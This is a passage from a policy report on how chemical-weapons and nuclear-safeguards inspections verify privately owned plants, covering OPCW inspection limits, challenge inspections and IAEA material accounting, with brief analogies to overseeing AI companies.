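The OPCW inspects Schedule 2 sites regularly, but it can give only limited assurance about any particular OCPF. Random selection is much better at detecting widespread cheating than a single offender. Suppose that 1 per cent of the 4,441 inspectable OCPFs were secretly making a Schedule 1 chemical, that each OCPF had an equal chance of selection, and that inspectors always recognized what they found. With 130 inspections a year, inspectors would have about a 73 per cent chance of catching at least one offender that year. If only one plant were cheating, the chance would be about 3 per cent. Even the 3 per cent figure assumes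 that the plant's managers could not hide the evidence after receiving 120 hours' notice.

Most governments that wanted a chemical weapon would probably need only one or two plants. They could leave those plants out of their declarations, and then no method of choosing which declared sites to inspect would find them.

### The yearly ceiling for each country

The Verification Annex limits Schedule 3 and OCPF inspections in one country to a combined total per calendar year of 20 or "three plus 5 per cent of the total number of plant sites declared" in these two categories, whichever is lower.

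India declared 40 Schedule 3 sites and 602 OCPFs for 2023, according to its National Authority CWC's *Declarations*. The formula of three plus 5 per cent of these 642 sites would allow 35 inspections a year, but the cap reduces this to 20. If all 642 sites were inspectable, the OPCW would need at least 32 years to visit each of them once, and about seven in ten would still be unvisited after ten years.

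The United Kingdom is far below the cap. In 2025, 66 organizations there declared OCPFs and none declared a Schedule 3 plant. If each organization had one site, the formula gave 6.3, so the OPCW could make six inspections. It made three, and at that rate visiting every site would take 22 years, compared with 11 at the full allowance.

| Declared Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs | Result of the formula | Ceiling | Years to visit every site once at the ceiling |
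|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 66 (United Kingdom, 2025) | 6.3 | 6 | 11 |
| 340 | 20 | 20 | 17 |
| 642 (India, 2023) | 35.1 | 20 | 32 |

Once a country has 340 sites, the cap takes effect, and adding more plants doesn't make it liable to more inspections. India had already passed that number in 2007, when it declared 390 sites in the two categories. Inspecting them all would have taken just under 20 years. A full round would now take 12 years longer, because the industry has grown under the same cap. In Britain, the number of organizations declaring OCPFs fell from 153 in 1998 to 66 in 2025, so each remaining site is more likely to be inspected than it would be in India.

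Governments agreed to this ceiling when they negotiated the Convention, and it applies equally to public and private plants. If India nationalized all 642 sites, the OPCW could still inspect only 20 of them a year. Inspectors could visit more if the members agreed to raise the ceiling, whoever owned the sites. The low coverage therefore reflects how much inspection governments would accept, and is little evidence of whether private companies are harder to inspect.

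A higher ceiling would not achieve much without more money. British inspections seem to have reached the ceiling in 2015, 2016, 2019 and 2024, but in 2025 they were only half of it, so the OPCW's own plan was presumably the tighter limit that year. At 140 inspections a year, covering every inspectable Schedule 3 plant and OCPF in the world would take 34 years, slightly longer than India's 32.

### Inspection numbers and the budget

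The OPCW made 241 industry inspections every year from 2015 to 2019. During the pandemic the number dropped to 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021. It then rose to 160 in 2022, 196 in 2023 and 200 in 2024, and stayed at 200 in 2025. The OPCW made seven more Schedule 2 inspections in 2025 than in 2024, and seven fewer at OCPFs.

Members have approved 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027. Their budget decision, OPCW (2025), allows total spending of €82.9 million in 2026 and €82.0 million in 2027. Of this, €33.2 million and €34.2 million go to verification, which also includes work unrelated to industry, such as checking the destruction of old and abandoned chemical weapons.

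The OPCW cannot count on all its members to pay on time. When members approved the budget, 32 States Parties were behind on their contributions. Late payments had forced the organization to take €3.0 million from its reserve for cash shortages in 2025. To save on travel, it often sends a team to more than one site on the same trip, and did so 54 times in 2024.

India was among the countries that wanted more inspections. Commenting on the OPCW's *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027*, the Indian delegation urged the organization to carry out all 241 inspections in 2027 and described this as a return to the earlier level rather than an increase. India has several hundred inspectable companies, so its position is some evidence that a state with a large private industry can support a more active inspectorate. But because of the cap of 20, India would not receive many of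 the extra inspections.

In March 2026 the Director-General warned the Executive Council that the OPCW might not be able to complete that year's plan. He cited worsening security, higher travel costs and restrictions on operations in several States Parties, and did not mention any refusal by companies. Inspectors had by then completed 45 of the 210 planned inspections, slightly ahead of an even pace for the year.

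### How members change the lists

Chemists can develop new weapons faster than governments can revise a treaty. The Convention deals with this partly by banning any toxic chemical that someone uses or intends to use as a weapon, whether or not it is on a schedule. The schedules determine only what states declare and what inspectors routinely check.

In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal with a Novichok agent, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists had developed. Using it as a weapon was already illegal, but Novichok agents were not on Schedule 1, so states did not have to declare them as Schedule 1 chemicals and the one-tonne limit did not apply to them.

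A full amendment to the Convention needs a special conference and ratification by governments. Article XV sets out a shorter procedure for technical changes to the schedules. A member proposes a change, the Director-General evaluates it, and the Executive Council makes a recommendation. If the Council recommends the change and no member objects within 90 days, the change is approved. If a member objects, the proposal goes to the Conference of the States Parties, where all members can vote. An approved change takes effect 180 days after the Director-General notifies the members.

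In October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichok agents to the Convention's schedules of chemicals. Russia followed with a proposal that covered another nerve agent and a group of toxic carbamates. The Conference approved additions from both proposals by consensus in November 2019, and they took effect on 7 June 2020. These were the first additions since the Convention began. The process took about 20 months from the first proposal, which would be slow for AI, where developers release new models every few months.

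Some dangerous chemicals are not on the treaty's lists. One is epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog. Chemists have been able to synthesize it since the 1990s, when they studied it as a possible painkiller. In February 2026 five European governments announced that someone had poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with it. The OPCW's Director-General responded that using any toxic chemical to kill or harm people makes it a chemical weapon, whatever its origin. But a laboratory could make epibatidine for research without declaring it, because it would make far less than the 200 tonnes at which a state must declare a site that makes unlisted chemicals of this kind.

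## What inspectors do at a chemical plant and what they have found

*Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a UK government guide for plant managers, describes what happens when the OPCW's random draw picks a privately owned OCPF in England.

### From the airport to the final report

The OPCW gives the UK National Authority at least 120 hours' notice of an inspection, and the authority telephones the company straight away. Usually two to four inspectors fly into one of six designated airports, where British escorts check their passports and compare their equipment with an approved list. The escort team is normally two ministry officials and a technical adviser from the defence laboratory at Porton Down.

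The inspectors bring a mandate from the OPCW's Director-General. It generally requires them to check that the declaration matches what they find, that the site has no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals, and that nobody is diverting scheduled chemicals to a banned purpose. The last check matters little at a plant that handles no scheduled chemicals.

At the plant, a manager briefs the inspectors for up to three hours, though one is usually enough. They need the briefing because the declaration contains almost nothing about the plant's processes, but it means the company gives them their first picture of the site. They may then take a tour. Before the inspection itself begins, they agree with the escorts and the company on a plan listing the areas they want to see.

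These areas usually extend beyond the production line to control rooms, warehouses, laboratories, waste treatment, disused plants and the first-aid room. Inspectors can watch staff take a sample or count stock and can question the people who run each area, but they do not operate equipment themselves.

The inspectors then check the declared figures against the company's production logs, invoices and accounting software. They also check who owns the site, which the company can prove with its entry in the public register of companies. Ownership is one line on the form, and a wrong name counts as a minor error.

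Within 24 hours of finishing the inspection, the team writes up its preliminary findings on an OPCW template that lists the declared figures beside the verified ones. The company and the National Authority read a draft and can suggest changes before the team leader and a representative of the state sign it. The final report usually follows within two weeks, after the team leader reviews the findings with supervisors in The Hague.

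### How a Schedule 2 inspection differs

An ink company that uses 15 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year would get a longer, more demanding visit. The table compares the two kinds of inspection, using the UK government guide, the Convention's Verification Annex and staffing figures from the OPCW annual report for 2024. An inspector-day is one inspector working for one day.

| | Schedule 2 site | OCPF |
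|---|---|---|
| Records checked | Three previous calendar years, and the current year to date | Previous calendar year, and the current year to date |
| What the records must establish | Where each declared chemical came from and went | Total output of unlisted organic chemicals |
| Average effort in 2024 | 18 inspector-days | 8 inspector-days |
| Facility agreement | Normal, unless the state and the OPCW agree that the site does not need one | Only if the state requests one |

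A facility agreement between the inspected state and the OPCW sets out how inspections at one site will work. For a Schedule 2 site, the two have 90 days after the first inspection to conclude it. The agreement fixes how often inspectors will come, how intensive their inspections will be, and what procedures they will follow. It can also settle practical matters, such as sampling points and safety rules, before inspectors arrive.

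The company is not a party to the agreement, since only the state answers to the OPCW. But under American law, the owner can help the government prepare for the negotiation and, as far as practicable, observe it. The owner of an OCPF can also ask the government to obtain an agreement for the site.

### What inspectors infer from records and equipment

Inspectors have the best evidence on whether a declaration is accurate. At a site with scheduled chemicals, they draw up a mass balance, which uses the amounts of a chemical that came in and went out to calculate how much should be left. If the ink company began the year with 2 tonnes of thiodiglycol, bought 15, used 14 and lost half a tonne as waste, it should have 2.5 tonnes left. If the inspectors find only 1.5 tonnes, the company has to explain the missing tonne.

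A company that falsified its stock ledger would also have to falsify the matching invoices, delivery notes and waste records, and suppliers and customers hold copies of some of these. The records are less useful to inspectors at "other chemical production facilities" (OCPFs), because they only have to confirm total output, which the declaration gives as a broad range.

Establishing that a Schedule 1 chemical is absent is harder. Inspectors can't look inside every vessel on a large site in a day, so they look for the things that making such a chemical would require. The UK government tells companies to expect questions about vapour detectors, air filters, high-security fencing, the medicines in the first-aid room and the nearest hospital. A plant that claims to make a mild solvent would need to explain why it filters its air and stocks antidotes to nerve agents. But a plant that makes insecticides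 or strong drugs could have good reasons for much of the same equipment.

Inspectors can also compare the piping with the company's engineering drawings and look for lines missing from the drawings. If maintenance records show that a reactor was out of service for a month while the plant kept using raw materials at the normal rate, inspectors would want to know where the materials went.

Inspectors also consider whether someone could convert the plant to make weapons. They ask about the number and size of reactors made of glass-lined steel or corrosion-resistant alloys, since some ingredients of chemical weapons would corrode ordinary steel. They also ask whether the plant works in batches and whether staff can set it up for more than one product. A flexible plant with these reactors would be easier to convert, but many drug and pesticide companies need that kind of plant.

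The Convention does not forbid companies from owning equipment that could be converted to make chemical weapons, and the OPCW's findings do not grade it. An "other chemical production facility" (OCPF) can therefore receive a clean report and still be quite easy to convert the following month. At a Schedule 2 site, the inspectors' assessment affects how soon they return.

### Sampling and analysis

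Chemical analysis gives inspectors evidence that does not depend on the company's records, and no state may refuse sampling altogether. Plant staff take the sample while the inspectors watch, and two extra inspectors usually join the team to do the analysis. The work needs about 20 square metres of laboratory space, preferably on the site. The main instrument separates the chemicals in a sample and breaks each into fragments, and the inspectors compare the pattern of fragments with the OPCW's library of known chemicals. Samples go to an outside laboratory only as a last resort.

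The method can reveal past activity because breakdown products of some weapons agents stay in equipment and waste long after the agents are gone. In November 2018 the OPCW detected a Schedule 2 chemical, from a family that includes ingredients of nerve agents, at Syria's government research centre in Barzah. Inspectors raised the finding again on a visit six years later and still did not get an explanation that resolved it. The inspections took place under a special arrangement for Syria, which called for two visits a year with access to every room, so the case is good evidence for the method but not for routine inspections of companies.

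Inspectors seldom take samples at commercial plants. The OPCW did so on 55 of 1,923 industry inspections from 2015 to 2024, or about 3 per cent. It took samples on 11 inspections in 2015, six in 2019, none in 2021 or 2022, and six in 2024. One of the six in 2024 was at a British plant making unlisted chemicals, and the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero reports another inspection with sampling in 2025.

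A clean result shows only that the instrument found no match in the material the staff collected. It cannot rule out a chemical in another building. The instrument may also miss a new agent that is not in its library.

### What routine inspections have found

The OPCW sorts the problems its inspectors find into three grades. The mildest is a recommendation to gather further information, which covers small errors such as an out-of-date address or the wrong number of plants. The company normally corrects these in its next declaration.

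An "issue requiring further attention" is more serious. The company may have left out a plant or a scheduled chemical, or its production figures may be badly wrong, and the state typically has to submit a corrected declaration. An "uncertainty" means that missing records or denied access to part of the site kept inspectors from confirming that the site is free of Schedule 1 production or that its declared chemicals went to permitted uses.

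The OPCW published these results for its 200 industry inspections in 2024. Some inspections may appear in more than one row.

| Result | Inspections | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 0 | 0% |
| Issue requiring further attention | 11 | 5.5% |
| Recommendation to give further information in declarations | 108 | 54% |
| Site not inspectable because of an error in the declaration | 3 | 1.5% |

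Most of the problems were therefore in the paperwork. Routine inspections work rather like audits. They evidently improve declarations, since more than half led inspectors to ask for more information.

The table shows that inspectors recorded no uncertainties in 2024 at any of the 200 sites, most of which were commercial. They should have recorded one if a company had withheld essential records or refused to open a building. This is strong evidence that inspectors can get into private plants and see what they ask for.

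The figure of zero uncertainties needs careful interpretation, because the state and the company both have good reason to find missing records before the report is final. An uncertainty suggests to every other member that the state is in breach, and in Britain it could also lead to the company's prosecution. Headquarters assigns the grade, and the team leader on site can only give an opinion about how serious an unresolved issue might be.

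No routine industry inspection has publicly exposed a chemical weapons programme. The known cases of concealment were revealed in other ways. In 2011, for example, Libya's new government declared mustard-filled munitions that Muammar Gaddafi's government had hidden from the OPCW.

A special OPCW team has raised 26 issues about Syria's declaration since 2014, and 19 were still open in March 2026. The Assad government admitted under the team's questioning to another production facility, four research facilities and work on six more chemical warfare agents, according to the OPCW. Since Assad fell in December 2024, inspectors and the new authorities have found large quantities of lethal weapons that his government never declared, as The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026) reports.

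The clean record at commercial plants could mean that companies are obeying the rules, perhaps partly because they expect inspectors, or that inspectors miss violations. If five of the 4,891 industry inspections up to August 2025, or about one in a thousand, had been at plants secretly making a weapon, and inspectors had a 50 per cent chance of noticing each time, the chance of a clean record would be about 3 per cent. With a 10 per cent chance of noticing each time, it would be about 59 per cent.

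The inspection record is some evidence against widespread, careless cheating at declared plants, but very little evidence against rare, careful cheating. Routine inspections also cannot cover plants that a government has not declared, which is partly why the Convention's negotiators created challenge inspections.

### The challenge inspection

Only a State Party can request a challenge inspection, but it can name any location in another State Party, declared or not. In his opening statement to the OPCW Executive Council in March 2026, the Director-General said his staff had no authority to act on their own initiative over alleged chemical attacks in Sudan. An OPCW official who suspected an undeclared plant would likewise have to wait for a government to request an inspection.

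The request goes to the Director-General and the Executive Council at the same time, and must identify the site and explain the concern. The inspection goes ahead unless a three-quarters majority of the Council, 31 of its 41 members, votes to stop it within 12 hours. The Council can stop it only if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. The accusing and accused states cannot take part in the decision.

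Part X of the Verification Annex sets the rest of the timetable.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The OPCW tells the inspected state which site it will visit | At least 12 hours before the team lands |
| The state starts recording vehicles that leave the site | Within 12 hours after the team lands |
| The state brings the team to the edge of the site | Within 36 hours after the team lands |
| The state lets the team inside | Within 108 hours after the team lands |
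| The inspection ends | After 84 hours, unless the state agrees to an extension |
| The OPCW completes its final report | Within 30 days after the inspection ends |

A state that disputes the boundary of the site can use up most of the 108 hours before letting anyone in. With the 12 hours' notice, it could have nearly 120 hours' warning, about as much as an aspirin manufacturer gets before a routine visit. The delay would be less useful than it sounds, because the state has to record traffic leaving the site and inspectors can take samples at its edge. Once inside, inspectors can work around the clock, although the state can still use managed access to protect unrelated secrets.

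After the inspection, the Council considers whether the inspected state broke the Convention and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. An accuser that abused this right may have to pay some of the cost.

### Why no government has asked for one

Governments do have suspicions, despite the lack of requests. Britain, for instance, accuses Russia of the 2018 Novichok attack in Salisbury and of using toxic chemicals on the battlefield in Ukraine. But these accusations concern attacks, and a request for a challenge inspection must name a site. Britain may not know which site in Russia to name, or it may know but not want to reveal how.

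Political risk is probably the greater obstacle. If inspectors went to a suspected plant and found nothing, its owner could cite the international inspection as proof of innocence, even if workers had moved the evidence the week before. The accused state could also respond by requesting an inspection of its own.

Governments also have gentler options, such as asking the OPCW for technical help, as Ukraine has done. Experts on three visits confirmed that samples from the battlefield contained a riot control agent, which the Convention bans as a method of warfare. In November 2026, Britain called for the OPCW to identify those responsible for the attacks in Ukraine, and for Sudan to complete its own national investigation (Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*).

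Syria was the most obvious candidate for a challenge inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) discussed the idea after the 2018 attack on Douma, which killed about 43 people. No state requested one. Member states instead set up special missions, which gave the OPCW a continuing role that a single 84-hour inspection could not have provided.

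Supporters of the challenge inspection argue that it can deter cheating even if nobody uses it. A government planning a secret plant knows that inspectors could arrive at short notice, and it cannot count on the Council to stop them. If that keeps governments from building such plants, nobody will have a reason to request an inspection. The argument is reasonable but almost impossible to test, because there is no evidence of the plants that governments were deterred from building.

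Critics reply that a threat weakens when nobody carries it out despite repeated accusations. Every year without a request gives a potential cheat more reason to think none will come. A first request would also raise practical and legal questions that no government has had to settle, including the one about American search warrants.

The OPCW tries to stay ready for challenge inspections by running practice inspections. In 2024 it also trained staff in skills such as negotiating access, managing evidence and interviewing witnesses. Many inspectors have gained field experience in Syria. The Executive Council's July 2025 agenda included a report on readiness for a challenge inspection (OPCW, 2025).

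In November 2026, the OPCW was missing about a quarter of its annual budget. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) attributes the shortfall largely to unpaid American contributions. The new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, asked all divisions to pause operations from 1 December, according to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026). A State Party can weaken inspections by withholding its dues, even if it never refuses inspectors access to a plant.

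Syria's record supports the critics. Assad's government kept parts of its chemical weapons programme hidden for more than a decade after joining the Convention, and the possibility of a challenge inspection did not persuade it to give them up. Other governments may have been more cautious, but there is no way to count them.

A recent case in Syria also shows that suspect items can disappear before inspectors arrive when there is no short deadline. In August 2025 the OPCW learned of 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo that might count as chemical weapons. It advised the new Syrian authorities to keep them where they were, but poor security delayed its visit until late January 2026. By then the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials told the inspectors that someone had removed them on 24 December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them.

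## Nuclear material accounting at privately operated plants

At most chemical plants, inspectors check whether the records make sense and look for anything suspicious. Nuclear inspectors also try to account for the material by weight. As in a bank audit, the company keeps a ledger, the inspectors compare it with the material on site, and someone has to explain any difference.

The rules come from the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually known as INFCIRC/153, which is the model for comprehensive safeguards agreements. It does not distinguish between public and private owners. Its objective is the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", and the IAEA has had to define both "timely" and "significant" numerically.

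### Significant quantities and deadlines

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, and most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent. Uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more counts as highly enriched. According to *Unsafeguardable*, a critical study of enrichment and reprocessing, the IAEA sets a significant quantity at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The timeliness goal is the longest time that should pass between a diversion and its detection.

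| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium, unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | One year |

Critics consider the first two quantities too large. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* gives estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. To build a 20-kiloton bomb, about the size of the one dropped on Nagasaki, a country with little technical skill would need 6 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium or 16 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. A highly skilled country would need 3 kilograms of the plutonium or 5 kilograms of the uranium. The IAEA's quantities allow for material lost during manufacture,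 which explains some of the gap but probably not all of it.

The one-month deadline may also be too long. The IAEA estimates that a state could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in seven to ten days, and plutonium oxide in one to three weeks. Inspectors could therefore meet their deadline and still be too late to stop a state that had prepared everything else in advance.

### From the plant's design to the inspector's scales

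Cameco, a Canadian company listed on the Toronto and New York stock exchanges, has a fuel factory at Port Hope, Ontario. The factory presses natural uranium powder into pellets and loads them into metal tubes for Canadian reactors. Canada has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, so the factory falls under the procedures in INFCIRC/153.

IAEA safeguards begin before any uranium arrives at a new plant. The state sends the agency design information, including the plant's purpose, capacity and layout, the route material takes through it, and the company's measurement methods. Inspectors may visit to check that the building matches the description. If the company later wants to change something that affects safeguards, the state must send the new design early enough for the IAEA to adjust.

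The IAEA uses the design to divide the plant into material balance areas. In each area, inspectors must be able to establish how much material enters, leaves and remains. A plant might have one area for its store of incoming powder and another for the production line. Smaller areas make it easier to locate a loss, but they need more measurements. A state can ask for a special area around a commercially sensitive step, so that inspectors can measure what enters and leaves it.

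The company records every batch in its ledger, along with the measurements behind each figure and the calibration of its instruments. It keeps these records for at least five years. Cameco reports to the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the national regulator, which reports to the IAEA. The state must report each month's changes in stock within 30 days of the end of the month. It must also send a full material balance within 30 days after the company takes stock of everything in the area.

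Inspectors check the reports against the ledger and the ledger against the uranium. They can weigh containers, test the accuracy of the company's scales, and use their own instruments. They can also watch staff take samples and get duplicates to analyze themselves. They may not operate the plant or direct its staff.

On routine visits, inspectors can see the records but can enter only places agreed in advance, called strategic points. The IAEA gives a week's notice for a factory like Cameco's, but only 24 hours for a plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent. It can make some routine inspections without notice.

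Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA also considers how far operators are "functionally independent" of the state's accounting system when it decides how much to inspect. The Canadian regulator doesn't run Cameco's factory, so it has less reason to cover up a mistake in the company's books than a government that checks the accounts of plants it runs itself. This is a slight argument against nationalizing companies to make verification easier, although a state company can also answer to an independent regulator.

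### Counting fuel at a reactor

Accounting is easiest at a reactor because the material comes in separate, numbered objects. At Mihama 3, a reactor operated by the investor-owned Japanese utility Kansai Electric Power, IAEA safeguards inspectors check whether all the fuel is still there. This work is separate from the IAEA's safety reviews. *IAEA sees commitment to safety at Kansai's Mihama unit 3* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that a team recently followed up a 2024 review of the reactor's long-term safety.

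The core of Mihama 3 holds 157 fuel assemblies, which are bundles of metal rods about four metres long. Each assembly has a serial number. Inspectors can count fresh assemblies on arrival, check the core when the operator opens the reactor to refuel, and count the spent assemblies in the cooling pool. Spent fuel gives off a faint blue glow in water, so inspectors can use a special viewer to distinguish it from a dummy.

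Two spent assemblies from a reactor of this type contain roughly one significant quantity of plutonium. If the ledger lists 400 assemblies and the inspectors find 398, the shortfall can't be a weighing error. An operator could try to replace individual rods with dummies, which a count of assemblies would miss, so inspectors also measure radiation from some of the assemblies.

Between visits, the IAEA relies on seals and cameras. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, but does not prevent it. One common type is a metal capsule on a wire. The IAEA records the unique markings inside each capsule before use, and inspectors later replace the seal and send the old one back to be compared with that record. Electronic seals pass light through a loop of optical fibre and record the time of every opening.

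Cameras watch the pool and the routes that a heavy fuel container would have to take. If a camera fails or someone breaks a seal, inspectors may have to count or measure everything again. The state must report without delay if a seal or barrier has changed unexpectedly in a way that would allow material to be removed. Some equipment sends its data to the IAEA remotely, which reduces the need for visits. In the year to June 2025, the IAEA approved routine use of remote data transmission at reactors in the United Arab Emirates.

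### Following uranium through an enrichment plant

Nuclear material is harder to account for at enrichment plants. At Gronau, in Germany, the partly private company Urenco feeds uranium into centrifuges as a gas, which inspectors can't count individually, as they can fuel assemblies.

The gas arrives and leaves in steel cylinders. Inspectors can weigh the cylinders and measure how much uranium-235 they contain. Suppose 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium enter the plant with 7.11 kilograms of uranium-235. If the plant produces 100 kilograms of uranium enriched to 4.5 per cent, the product contains 4.5 kilograms of uranium-235. The other 900 kilograms should then contain the remaining 2.61 kilograms, or 0.29 per cent. If inspectors measure only 0.25 per cent, about 0.36 kilograms of uranium-235 is missing from the account.

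This calculation can reveal that someone has removed declared uranium, but not that the company has brought in extra uranium and enriched it off the books, because that material would never enter the ledger. An operator might also rearrange the centrifuges to make highly enriched uranium. Inspectors therefore visit the centrifuge halls, under rules that protect the machines' design, and wipe surfaces with cloths. A laboratory can detect highly enriched uranium in a particle of dust too small to see, without a precise measurement of the whole plant.

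### Material unaccounted for

Every balance ends with a figure called material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a natural uranium fuel factory starts the year with 120 tonnes, receives 900 and ships 880. It should have 140 tonnes left. If staff find 139.8 tonnes when they take stock, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 0.2 tonnes, or 200 kilograms.

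A MUF of 200 kilograms can arise without any theft, because powder sticks to pipes and filters, some goes out with the waste, and every scale is slightly wrong. The MUF can also be negative, meaning that the factory appears to have gained uranium. INFCIRC/153 therefore requires the IAEA to state the MUF for each area together with its limits of accuracy. Inspectors must then judge whether the figure is larger than ordinary errors would explain.

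The errors matter most at reprocessing plants, which dissolve spent fuel in acid and separate the plutonium. Japan's Rokkasho plant is the main example outside the nuclear-weapon states. It is designed to separate up to 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, according to The Japan Times' *New delay to Japan's atomic fuel processing plant* (2014).

If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms a year and measures its yearly balance with a standard error of 1 per cent, that error is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. If nothing is missing, the material unaccounted for (MUF) will be within 80 kilograms of zero in about two years out of three.

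Inspectors must choose how large the MUF can be before they raise an alarm. If they accept a false alarm in 5 per cent of the years when nothing is taken, they must set the threshold at 1.645 standard errors of 80 kilograms each, or about 132 kilograms. A thief who took 132 kilograms would have an even chance of escaping notice, because measurement errors would push the MUF below the threshold half the time. For inspectors to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a loss, it must exceed the threshold by another 1.645 standard errors, which brings it to about 3.3 × 80, or 264 kilograms. That is enough for 33 bombs by the IAEA's measure.

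A theft of only 8 kilograms would raise the chance of an alarm from 5 to about 6 per cent. Inspectors could lower the threshold enough to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting such a theft, but they would then get a false alarm in about 94 per cent of years when nothing was stolen. No company or government would tolerate that for long, and people would soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

The same calculation gives much better results at some other plants. The table uses the standard errors the IAEA has traditionally expected for each type of plant, and the amounts of material are illustrative.

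| Type of plant | Material handled in a year | Standard error | Loss detectable with 95% probability | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium fuel factory | 900 tonnes of uranium | 0.3%, or 2.7 tonnes | 8.9 tonnes | 0.9 |
| Enrichment plant | 30 tonnes of uranium-235 | 0.2%, or 60 kg | 198 kg | 2.6 |
| Plutonium fuel factory | 2 tonnes of plutonium | 0.5%, or 10 kg | 33 kg | 4 |
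| Reprocessing plant | 8 tonnes of plutonium | 1%, or 80 kg | 264 kg | 33 |

Yearly accounting can therefore work at a factory like Cameco's but not, by itself, at a large reprocessing plant. Either plant could be privately owned, but they differ in how much of their material is needed to make a bomb and how accurately anyone can measure it. Inspectors might have a similar problem at an AI company if they tried to find one forbidden training run by comparing the company's total computing work with its records, because a 1 per cent error in the total could be larger than the run.

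### More frequent balances, process monitoring and containment

One response is to calculate the balance more often. If the plant does this every month, each balance covers about 667 kilograms of plutonium. With the same 1 per cent error, the uncertainty falls to 6.7 kilograms and the detectable loss to 22 kilograms, which is still nearly three significant quantities. Operators can't empty a reprocessing plant every month to measure its contents, so they must estimate how much plutonium is still in the tanks and pipes, which adds to the error.

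Monthly balances help most against a sudden theft. Someone who took a little each month would be harder to catch. If each month's error were independent, many errors would cancel out over the year, leaving a total uncertainty of about 23 kilograms and a detectable loss of 76 kilograms. But some errors repeat, such as those from a tank gauge that reads 1 per cent too high in January and will probably do the same in February. If every error repeated, the yearly uncertainty would return to 80 kilograms.

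Process monitoring adds evidence that does not depend on the yearly total. Sensors record the level, density and temperature of the liquid in each tank. If a tank loses 50 litres and the next one gains only 45, inspectors can ask about it straight away. They need to check that the readings have not been falsified, since some sensors belong to the operator or share its equipment. At Rokkasho, inspectors also checked the pipes and tanks during construction, before radiation made many of them inaccessible.

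The building also provides protection, because reprocessing takes place behind thick concrete walls with few openings, which cameras and radiation detectors can monitor. A detector might detect a few kilograms of plutonium leaving by an unusual route, a loss too small to show up in the yearly accounts. The detector would not help if someone disguised the plutonium as waste or used a route that inspectors had overlooked.

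### What critics say remains

Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology examined these problems in a 1990 paper for the Nuclear Control Institute, an American group that campaigned against the use of plutonium as fuel. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* treats Miller's paper as the classic account and attributes the IAEA's trouble to both technical and political obstacles. Cameras, sensors and frequent balances make theft riskier, but critics in this tradition object that nobody can reliably quantify how much riskier. A MUF calculation, by contrast, has a stated chance of missing a loss.

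The Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project, a research group at the University of Texas, announced a similar conclusion in *IAEA Cannot Safeguard Nuclear Facilities against Theft, Diversion of Bomb-Grade Material* (2014). It found that inspectors still could not confidently detect the removal of many bombs' worth of material in time. The group wanted governments to stop the spread of enrichment and reprocessing because it believed better inspections would not be enough.

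The IAEA's standing advisory group on safeguards was less worried. In 2004, it found the agency's criteria basically sound and gave priority to wider use of integrated safeguards, which combine routine inspections with the broader powers of the Additional Protocol. Those broader powers help inspectors look for the secret plant a state would need to turn diverted plutonium into a weapon. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* warns that this priority should not displace better accounting at declared plants.

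Both arguments are partly right. A state that diverted plutonium would have to hide the bomb-making as well as the theft, so the 264-kilogram figure alone makes an undetected bomb seem more likely than it is. But the gap in the accounts could greatly help a state with well-hidden workshops, and a terrorist group could make stolen plutonium dangerous without a large secret programme.

Such errors have occurred at Tokai in Japan. In 2003 the government acknowledged that 206 kilograms of plutonium were unaccounted for at the small reprocessing plant there after about 25 years of operation, roughly 3 per cent of what the plant should have separated. It later reduced the figure to 59 kilograms, mainly by recalculating how much had gone into waste or decayed. At a plutonium fuel factory on the same site, about 70 kilograms of plutonium had built up inside the equipment by 1994.

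A state-owned body ran both Tokai plants, but this did not make the plutonium any easier to measure. There is no evidence that anyone diverted it. The cases show that even a cooperative government can take years to explain a discrepancy of enough plutonium for several bombs.

### The unfinished plant at Rokkasho

Rokkasho should have been a much larger test of accounting at a commercial plant. Argus Media's *Japan faces further delay in nuclear fuel recycling* (2024) describes its operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited (JNFL), as a joint venture of Japanese power utilities. Reuters' *Japan Nuclear Fuel says reprocessing plant completion delayed due to screening process* names Kansai Electric and Tokyo Electric Power among the owners. JNFL is not wholly private, because the government took control of Tokyo Electric Power in 2012 after the Fukushima disaster.

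JNFL began building the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in 1993 and planned to finish in 1997. It tested the plant with real spent fuel between 2006 and 2008 and found technical problems (Suzuki 2023, *Rokkasho redux*). It has postponed completion 27 times, and the current deadline is the end of March 2027.

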